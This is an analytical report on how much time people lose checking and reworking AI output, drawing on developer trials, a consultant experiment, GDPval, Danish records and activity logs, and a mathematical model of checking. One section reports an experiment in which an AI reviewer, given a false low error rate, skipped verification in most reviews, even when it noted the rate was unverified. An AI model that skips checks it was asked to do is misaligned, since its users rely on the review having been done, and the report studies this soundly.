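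Of all the measurements in these experiments, this is the closest to a timed record of checking and rework, and it covers people's own AI output. It can't be converted into a share of time saved, because on average the developers saved no time.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, October 2026), an independent reanalysis of METR's published data, found that the size of the slowdown depends on the method of averaging. It reproduced the 19% with METR's method, which averages the proportional change across tasks and so describes a typical task. Comparing total hours instead gave 24%, because times with AI were more spread out, and tasks that badly overran added many hours to the total but counted for less in METR's average. Workday also divided totals, so 24% is more comparable to its ratio. The 24% includes an adjustment because the coin toss happened to assign slightly longer tasks to AI. Without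 that adjustment, the slowdown in total hours is 34%.

Lijo also found that the evidence for a slowdown is borderline. With a method better suited to a group of only 16 people, the interval around the 19% slowdown runs from 0.2% less time to 41.6% more. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so AI could have sped up as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

The trial also produced some evidence on corrections made after someone else had checked the work. Before an open-source project accepts new code, another developer usually reviews it and may ask for changes. Lijo calculated that the developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes on these changes when they had been allowed to use AI, and 9.7 minutes when they had not. The difference could be due to chance.

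If the averages are right, about two-thirds of the correction time after AI-assisted work (9.7 of 14.9 minutes) would have been necessary anyway. This agrees with evidence from BetterUp's survey that much of Workday's 37% is ordinary correction. Neither METR nor Lijo timed the reviewers, who are in the same position as the colleague receiving the faulty slide deck.

### METR's later trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers were using AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole programming task and not just suggest lines of code. METR (2026) published the results in February:

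| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so chance alone could explain either saving. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup.

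The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks, chosen by coin toss, without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The trial did not record this kind of saving, which cuts the time by 90%.

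METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made doing slow tasks by hand even less attractive. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. METR concludes that its estimates of the time saved are probably too low, and that the saving could be much larger for the tasks and developers it missed.

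The blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much larger the saving in METR's experiment would be if the missing tasks and developers were included. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* found a saving of 6% across the whole sample, with 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. If half of all tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled the ones that gained most in the sample, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI, but the calculation includes nothing close to a task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two, so the size of the saving remains unknown.

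Better tools may partly explain why returning developers went from a loss of 19% to a saving of 18%. The whole change can't be attributed to the tools, because the pay and the choice of tasks also changed, and only ten people were involved.

### What programmers say they gain

In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, which would cut a three-hour task to one hour, a time saving of 67%. The returning developers' 18% time saving is equivalent to working about 1.2 times as fast.

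The two groups did different work, and the trial probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. But METR gives several reasons to doubt the survey answers. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

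Respondents gave much lower figures when METR asked about the value of their work instead of its speed, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but matters little to the project. The time savings reported to Workday may include work like this.

METR designed two of its questions about value to produce roughly matching answers, but the answers did not match. People evidently find it hard to compare their work with an imagined version without AI, even when the questions are carefully designed. Workday's 37% is time lost to rework as a share of the time respondents estimated AI saved them, which requires the same kind of comparison. If respondents overstated their savings by 50% but reported rework correctly, the true share lost would be about 55%.

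### Consultants and wrong answers

The leading experiment on office work shows how AI can save time by letting mistakes through. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The experiment used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and the results first circulated that September (Harvard Business School, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026), so they are better evidence of how people treat unreliable output than of what AI can do now.

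About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as proposing products and drafting a press release. The researchers had tested these tasks to make sure GPT-4 could handle them. Consultants with AI worked about 25% faster, and graders scored their answers about 32% higher.

The other half had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would usually get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the correct answer depended on details in interviews with the company's staff.

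| Group | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and introduction | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% |

The consultants with AI were still faster, by 18% without the introduction and 30% with it, but on average they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Those who had received the introduction made more mistakes than the other AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. This is another reason to doubt that training people to use AI necessarily reduces rework.

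Graders who did not know the right answer also rated the recommendations for clarity and persuasiveness. The AI users scored higher even when their advice was wrong, so a client would have had few outward signs of the error.

The experiment timed the consultants only until they handed in their answers, so it recorded the time saved but not the rework that wrong answers would have caused. Lijo calculated how much rework would cancel the saving. In a group of 100 consultants with GPT-4 and the introduction, AI saves about 1,150 minutes and produces 24 or 25 additional wrong answers. If correcting each one takes more than about 47 minutes, the group loses time overall. For consultants with GPT-4 alone, the limit is 49 minutes. Redoing the whole task without AI takes about 38 minutes, so the group would still save time if the client noticed the mistakes at once, but not if the company had already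 invested in the wrong brand.

Other experiments found clearer gains. In Lijo's summary of earlier trials, people given AI for writing tasks took 40% less time and got grades 18% higher, and programmers using an AI assistant on a set exercise finished in 56% less time. Becker and colleagues argue that such programming exercises are a poor guide to normal programming, because they are self-contained and resemble the models' training data. In contrast to the consultants, doctors in another trial took about two minutes longer per case with AI and reasoned slightly better.

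### Adding review to the time AI takes

OpenAI's GDPval is a set of tasks for comparing AI models with professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and accountants. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated how much time an expert would save on 220 of the tasks by starting from an AI draft. They calculated the savings without timing experts doing the tasks with AI, but theirs is one of the few estimates to deduct the time spent on both checking and redoing work.

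An expert needs 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks unaided, and about 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, writes one in about four and a half minutes. Other experts preferred its draft to a professional's work 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the expert reviews the draft and, in the other 61% of cases, throws it away and does the whole task by hand:

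4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

Dividing 404 by 360 gives a speed-up of 1.12 times. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the speed-up is 1.39 times. The results for OpenAI's earlier models show how much review and redoing matter:

| Model | Drafts preferred to the expert's work | Speed-up without review | Speed-up with one draft | Speed-up with repeated drafts |
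|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

An expert who kept asking GPT-4o for new drafts would take more than twice as long as one who worked without it.

The time lost can also be expressed as a share of the time saved, as in Workday's ratio. Using GPT-5's draft without reading it would save the expert just under 400 minutes. Reviewing the draft takes 109 of those minutes, and redoing the failures takes an average of 246. The expert therefore loses 89% of the saving with a single draft and about 72% with repeated drafts.

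The assumption that experts redo every losing draft from scratch is pessimistic, because a draft can be worse than a professional's work and still be usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to judge a sample of the losing drafts, only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only that share, the average task would take about 185 minutes and the loss would fall to 45%. Lijo considered the extreme case in which failed drafts take no time to fix. Review time alone would then limit the speed-up to 3.56 times, and the loss would be 27%.

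For the same model and the same tasks, the loss ranges from 27% to 89%, depending on what happens to an imperfect draft. Workday's 37% is within that range, but this does little to confirm it, because the range is so wide and Workday asked mainly about rework on other people's output.

Some of the inputs are also doubtful. The 109 minutes is how long experts took to grade a draft for the first time while comparing it with at least one other piece of work. Someone checking a single draft in their own job might be quicker. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the time that firms normally spend reviewing work by people. Correcting either point would make AI look better. But they also favour AI by assuming that reviewers catch every failure and by leaving out the damage from a catastrophic mistake. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and a model with fewer failed drafts would reduce the time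 spent redoing work but not the time spent reviewing it.

No 2026 trial, including the trials of training described earlier, appears to have timed office workers as they corrected AI output.

### Danish employment records

Even if AI saves time on individual tasks, rework and other new duties could use up that time. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for changes in people's actual hours and pay in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records. The workers were in 11 occupations where AI chatbots should be especially useful, including software developers, teachers, accountants and office clerks.

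The study compares people who had used chatbots at work with similar people who had not, both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, because users already earned more than non-users before the launch. After allowing for that earlier difference, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out an average change of more than 2% by the end of 2024. They also found no effect on earnings among daily users or people who said AI saved them more than an hour a day.

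An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put average time savings at 3%, or just over an hour in a forty-hour week. If people had worked an hour less each week, the records should have shown it. Instead, 85% of users said they spent saved time on other tasks, and about 30% said they spent more time on the same task. Fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure, which is hard to reconcile with the Korean finding that about a third of saved time became leisure. Workers may be reluctant to admit taking breaks, or Danish and Korean workplaces may differ.

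The unchanged hours are therefore consistent with a lot of rework or none. An employee who saves an hour and spends it correcting a colleague's document has the same recorded hours as one who spends it on a new project.

In the survey part of the study, between 8% and 18% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI, with the higher shares at workplaces that actively promoted it. Of the new tasks related to AI, 35% involved reviewing the quality of its output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Not all of this is rework, since many teachers, for example, reported having to detect homework that pupils had written with AI.

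In the Danish survey, 4% of people who had never used AI reported that it had created work for them, as did 10% of the teachers among them. Neither Workday's survey nor the surveys of the whole working population could record time lost by these people. The Danish survey did not measure how many hours the new tasks took.

### Activity logs

ActivTrak sells software that records which applications and websites employees use. Its *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) compares the activity of 10,584 people in the 180 days before they started using AI and the 180 days after. Time spent on email rose by 104%, on chat and messaging by 145%, and on business management tools by 94%. Time did not fall in any category. ActivTrak concludes that AI adds to existing work without replacing any of it.

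Fortune (2026) reported that time spent on "every job responsibility" had risen by between 27% and 346%. But those figures are for types of application and can't describe people's total workload. If the categories covered the whole day and time in each had risen by at least 27%, an eight-hour day would have grown to more than ten hours. TechIntelPro reported that the average working day in ActivTrak's data became 2% shorter between 2023 and 2025. That average covers a wider group than the 10,584 AI users, but such a large increase among them would still be surprising. The software may simply have recorded more of their activity in the later period.

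ActivTrak's published summary also gives no comparison with people who did not start using AI over the same months. People may start using AI when they change roles or join a busy project, and they would then send more email with or without it. In the Danish study, the difference in earnings between users and non-users predated ChatGPT, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have been misleading.

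A log can show that someone had a document open for an hour, but not whether they were writing or correcting it. ActivTrak reports that AI users' focused time fell by 23 minutes a day. Checking and correcting could have caused this, but so could more messages, or AI taking over long stretches of drafting that people used to do without interruption. ActivTrak therefore measured a possible effect of rework, not rework itself. *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026), a larger follow-up by the company, covers 120,620 people up to mid-2026 and finds that deep use of AI in everyday workflows is still rare.

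The logs are more useful as a check on how much people say they use AI. According to TechIntelPro, ActivTrak found the highest productivity among people who spend 7% to 10% of their time in AI tools, but only 3% of users reach that range. Seven percent of a forty-hour week is 2.8 hours, while Glean's respondents reported spending about 17 hours a week with AI and users in the American tracker reported about six. The logs may miss AI features inside other software, and they include many occasional users, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some people overestimate both the time they spend with AI and the time it saves.

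### What a direct measurement would need

Timing and activity logs can reveal errors that survey answers alone cannot, such as the developers' mistaken belief that they were working faster. But none of these studies measured Workday's ratio. METR timed people correcting their own AI output, but AI saved no time on average in that trial. The consultants' experiment measured time saved but ended before anyone corrected the output. The Danish records and the activity logs do not separate rework from other tasks.

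An employer could measure the ratio directly by randomly choosing which documents staff may write with AI, then recording how long each one takes to write and how long all its recipients spend correcting it. The documents written without AI would show how much correction is normal. Lijo recommends that an independent checker also look for mistakes in the finished documents from both groups, without knowing which group each came from.

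## Why checking takes time, and whether better models reduce it

People who write a document themselves usually know when it is finished, but people checking an AI draft have no obvious point at which to stop, because they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Karen Feigh, an engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology who studies how people work with automated systems, makes this argument in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article from The Conversation that the Kansas Press Association republished in November.

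### Why people miss errors

Feigh compares AI to a fast, polished intern whose good and bad work sound equally confident. This is a problem because, according to research on reading, people are more inclined to believe text that is easy to read. They also remember what they wrote much better than what they only read, so someone reviewing an AI draft starts out knowing less about it than if they had written it.

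Rare errors are especially hard to catch. Airport security staff miss unusual threats more often than common ones, because it is easy to conclude that a rare threat is not there. A finance team whose AI tool has got 99 reports right may be just as unprepared for a mistake in the hundredth. Once the team finds the mistake, somebody still has to fix it and check the new version. People are less likely to fix a mistake when the fix takes more work.

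Much of this research predates today's AI, and Feigh does not claim it establishes a universal "tax" on AI work. The article also cites METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down, but checking explains only part of that slowdown.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives more direct evidence from an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden fault. Participants who missed the hidden faults were often highly confident. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the fault, or misread the evidence they had, so spending longer on the same checks would not have helped them.

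Most people say they check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% considered its results very trustworthy. Of those who answered a question about checking, about 75% said they check AI output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources. This is compatible with Lockey and Gillespie's finding that most employees who use AI have relied on its output without checking it, because the same person may check a contract but not an email.

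### How long it is worth checking

Lijo, the independent researcher who reanalysed METR's data, treats checking as a search for something that may not be there. The mathematics comes from a 1946 US Navy report on how to search. The model has five main quantities:

- q is the probability that an AI draft contains an error.
- V is the number of minutes someone spends checking the draft.
- κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error when there is one.
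- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error that somebody has found.
- c is the number of minutes an escaped error costs later, an escaped error being a mistake that nobody catches before people use the work.

If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If κ is five minutes, checking for five minutes will find 63% of errors, ten minutes 86% and fifteen minutes 95%. Each extra five minutes finds fewer errors than the last, so at some point further checking takes more time than it saves.

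Finding an error saves c − R minutes, because someone spends R on the repair instead of c on the consequences. At the start of a check, the chance of finding an error is about q/κ per minute. Checking therefore saves more time than it takes only if q/κ × (c − R) is greater than 1, which is the same as:

q > κ/(c − R)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so an escaped error takes ten hours to sort out. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%, so checking drafts is worthwhile only if the tool gets more than about one in 118 wrong.

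Above the threshold, the best moment to stop is when the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error has fallen to the threshold itself. The time this takes depends on the natural logarithm (ln) of the error rate:

V = κ × ln(q ÷ threshold)

The table applies these formulas to tools with different error rates. All times are averages per draft.

| Drafts with an error | Checking | Repairs | Drafts with an escaped error | Later cost of escaped errors |
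|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 0.85% | 5.1 minutes |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 0.85% | 5.1 minutes |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.1 minutes | 0.85% | 5.1 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | Almost none | 0.85% | 5.1 minutes |
| 0.5% | None | None | 0.5% | 3 minutes |

Cutting the error rate from 20% to 2% saves 11.5 minutes of checking, and so does cutting it from 10% to 1%. Every tenfold cut saves about 2.3 times κ, as long as the error rate stays above the threshold.

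When the tool in this example gets 10% of drafts wrong, repairs take up only about 7% of the time the user spends on checking and repairs. If people took a survey question about correcting AI output literally, they would leave out the time spent checking, which is most of the time lost.

The share of drafts that still contain an error after checking is 0.85% for every tool above the threshold. A better tool makes fewer errors, but its users stop checking sooner, and the two effects cancel out. On this reasoning, better AI makes careful people faster without making their finished work more accurate, until the AI is good enough to use unchecked.

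### Why over-trust looks fast

Checking also limits how much time AI can save. Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand, and doing it with AI takes P minutes of prompting, L minutes of waiting and V minutes of checking. Even if no draft needs repair, the speed-up is at most H/(P + L + V). If a 90-minute task needs six minutes of prompting and waiting and 12.3 minutes of checking, AI can make it at most 4.9 times as fast.

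The easiest way around this limit is not to check. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst spends 28 minutes less on the brief but sends it out with two wrong figures.

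The model gives an estimate of the time lost to this kind of over-trust. Suppose that a tool gets 10% of drafts wrong but its user believes the figure is 1%. The user checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and makes fewer repairs, so each draft seems to take about 12 minutes less. But 8.5% of drafts now go out with an error instead of 0.85%, which adds an average of 46 minutes of lost time later, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft.

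Too much caution does less harm than too little. Someone who overestimates a tool's error rate tenfold wastes about seven minutes per draft. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, worry that organisations will become too trusting. If expert reviewers resign, their replacements may be more junior colleagues who trust AI more readily and sign its output off quickly.

### Who pays when the sender does not check

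In the model so far, people choose how long to check as if they would bear all the consequences of an error they miss. At work, many of those consequences fall on somebody else. *AI Debt* (2026) compares the result to "technical debt", the extra work that programmers create for later when they write software in a hurry, except that with AI the person who creates the extra work often isn't the one who has to do it. Judges, teachers, managers and clients may have to fix work that the sender didn't check.

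An analyst may have little reason to prevent this. If an escaped error takes up ten hours of work but only one of those hours is the analyst's, a purely self-interested analyst would check drafts only if more than 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, of them were wrong.

Workday's rework question was about the part of the cost that senders pass on. Whether better AI reduces that part depends on what the senders do. The next table uses the same invented figures for a 90-minute brief that takes six minutes of prompting and waiting:

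| Sender | Drafts with an error | Time the sender saves | Cost to recipients | Cost as a share of time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks for the best length of time | 10% | 71 minutes | 5 minutes | 7% |
| Checks for the best length of time | 2% | 80 minutes | 5 minutes | 6% |
| Never checks | 10% | 84 minutes | 60 minutes | 71% |
| Never checks | 2% | 84 minutes | 12 minutes | 14% |

The pattern is more useful than the percentages, which mean little because ten hours is a lot to lose to one error and part of it might represent a lost client rather than rework. If senders pass on AI output unread, a better tool reduces recipients' losses almost in proportion to the drop in errors. If senders check carefully, the better tool mostly saves their own time, and a ratio like Workday's hardly changes. Many AI users admit to skipping checks some of the time, so real workplaces probably fall in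 between.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model reviewed AI-written briefs that each gave nine figures from company accounts, some with one planted error. It could look up the lines of the accounts one at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

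When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. But in 96% of its reviews it checked either every figure or none, while the formula predicts a gradual increase. It checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews at an error rate of 2%, and every figure in all reviews at 10% or higher.

Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Using the time values in its instructions, the false reassurance saved 21 minutes per draft and lost 135. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

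The experiment's one reviewer was not a person, and it received exact costs and probabilities, which office workers seldom have. It was also certain to find any planted error if it looked up all nine figures, so the experiment provides little evidence for or against the prediction that careful users send out the same share of faulty drafts whatever the tool's error rate.

### Where the model breaks down

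The model assumes that a draft contains at most one important error, that repairs don't introduce new ones, and that nobody wastes time on false alarms. It also assumes that people know the error rate and decide in advance how long to check.

Some of its results depend on these assumptions. If people stop checking at the first error they find, better tools lead to slightly more missed errors. Errors are missed in 0.6% of drafts when 30% of drafts are wrong, and in 0.84% when 2% are wrong. Lijo also tried two other formulas for the chance of finding an error. With these, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of drafts with a missed error was no longer constant. The prediction about over-trust was less sensitive to the assumptions. In 12 comparisons, users who over-trusted the tool never took longer or missed fewer errors than users who judged it accurately.

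A more serious doubt is that the model treats κ as fixed. If people overlook rare errors, as research on airport screening suggests, κ rises as AI improves. Suppose a tool's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and reviewers who seldom see a mistake now take ten minutes to find one instead of five. The threshold rises to 1.7%, and so does the share of drafts with an escaped error, which is double the share with the worse tool. *Looks Fine to Me* raises a different problem, since someone who runs the wrong kind of check may never find the error.

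Making AI output easier to check would help in either case. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5 while the tool still gets 10% of drafts wrong, the best checking time drops from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and half as many drafts contain an error that the checker misses. This supports Workday's advice that employers set rules for sourcing.

How easily answers can be checked may also explain why AI helps more in some jobs than in others. In the Taipei Times (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey describes a large study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average, with much larger gains for novices. Frey attributes this partly to standardised tasks, which make answers easier to evaluate.

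Using AI to help with the checking can make people miss more errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements of AI output from 416 people and found that those with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Help Nearly Halved Their Ability to Catch Its Mistakes*, reports that people caught 36.7% of the errors on their own and 20.6% with help. Their overall accuracy did not show this drop, because the help also made them more accurate when the AI was right. It was 62.5% alone, and 61.7% or 64.5% with help, depending on the assistant.

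### Whether the loss has fallen since November 2025

AI has improved a great deal since Workday's respondents answered. When the survey came out, Axios suggested the problem could soon resolve itself because AI tools were rapidly improving at real work. It cited a new Anthropic tool for routine office tasks, which AI had coded in less than a week and a half. This example shows how quickly new tools can arrive, but not how often their output needs correcting.

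The Remote Labor Index is better evidence. It tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) reported a best score of 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. AI can now save people whole days on work they could not usefully hand to it a year earlier, which should reduce the share of saved time that goes to rework.

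Checking time per project may have fallen much less. The success rate rose more than sixteenfold, but the failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 58.7%. In the checking model, this drop in failures shortens the best checking time by about half of κ, the time it takes to find an error, or by 2.5 minutes if κ is five minutes. This estimate is rough, because a project can fall short of professional standards without containing a hidden error, and freelance projects are harder than most office documents.

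On simple tasks, checking may already be a waste of time. In Lijo's experiment, a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs with no errors of its own. Having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review such briefs took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write them alone, and the review found nothing to correct. From the 140 clean drafts, Lijo could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 2.1%. A full check would have been worthwhile only if the rate had reached 4.5%.

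Few employers count errors like this, and strict standards require checking many drafts. To be 95% confident that a tool's error rate is below the 0.85% threshold in the earlier example, an employer would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. A new version of the tool could have a different error rate, so the employer would have reason to repeat the check.

Current models are also less consistent than their average scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer every question in a group of close variants correctly on every repeated try. A worker who has seen AI handle a task well therefore can't assume that it will do so again. The test exaggerates the problem for ordinary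 office writing, since its designers chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved interpreting images.

People may also have more to check. Shi and colleagues observe that AI output gets longer and more complex with each generation of models. The number of documents also matters. In the first table above, cutting the error rate from 20% to 2% reduces checking and repairs from 17.7 minutes per draft to 4.4, but someone who then handles four times as many drafts spends as long on them as before. That person's colleagues also receive four times as many errors that checking missed. The share of saved time lost to rework could still fall, because the extra drafts save time too. In September 2026, Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* reported that scientists were still spending some of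 the time AI saved them on checking its work.

Experience could also increase checking if, as Workday's Gerrit Kazmaier told Axios, skilled users learn more of the ways AI goes wrong. The survey by Kelley and colleagues supports this. People who were very familiar with generative AI had about 2.6 times the odds of believing that it often makes mistakes, compared with people who did not know it, after adjusting for other attitudes. More checking can be an improvement. If the over-trusting user in the earlier example learns the tool's true error rate, they will spend 11.5 more minutes checking each draft but save far more time than that because fewer errors will escape.

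Surveys that repeat a question over time would answer this more directly than benchmarks. The quarterly tracker of American workers does this for time saved. Although AI models improved greatly between November 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the average saving per user does not seem to have risen. But the share of workers using AI almost doubled over that period, and the new users may have used it less or for tasks where it helps less. The tracker also leaves out repairs by colleagues, so it cannot show whether the rework that Workday asked about has gone up or down.
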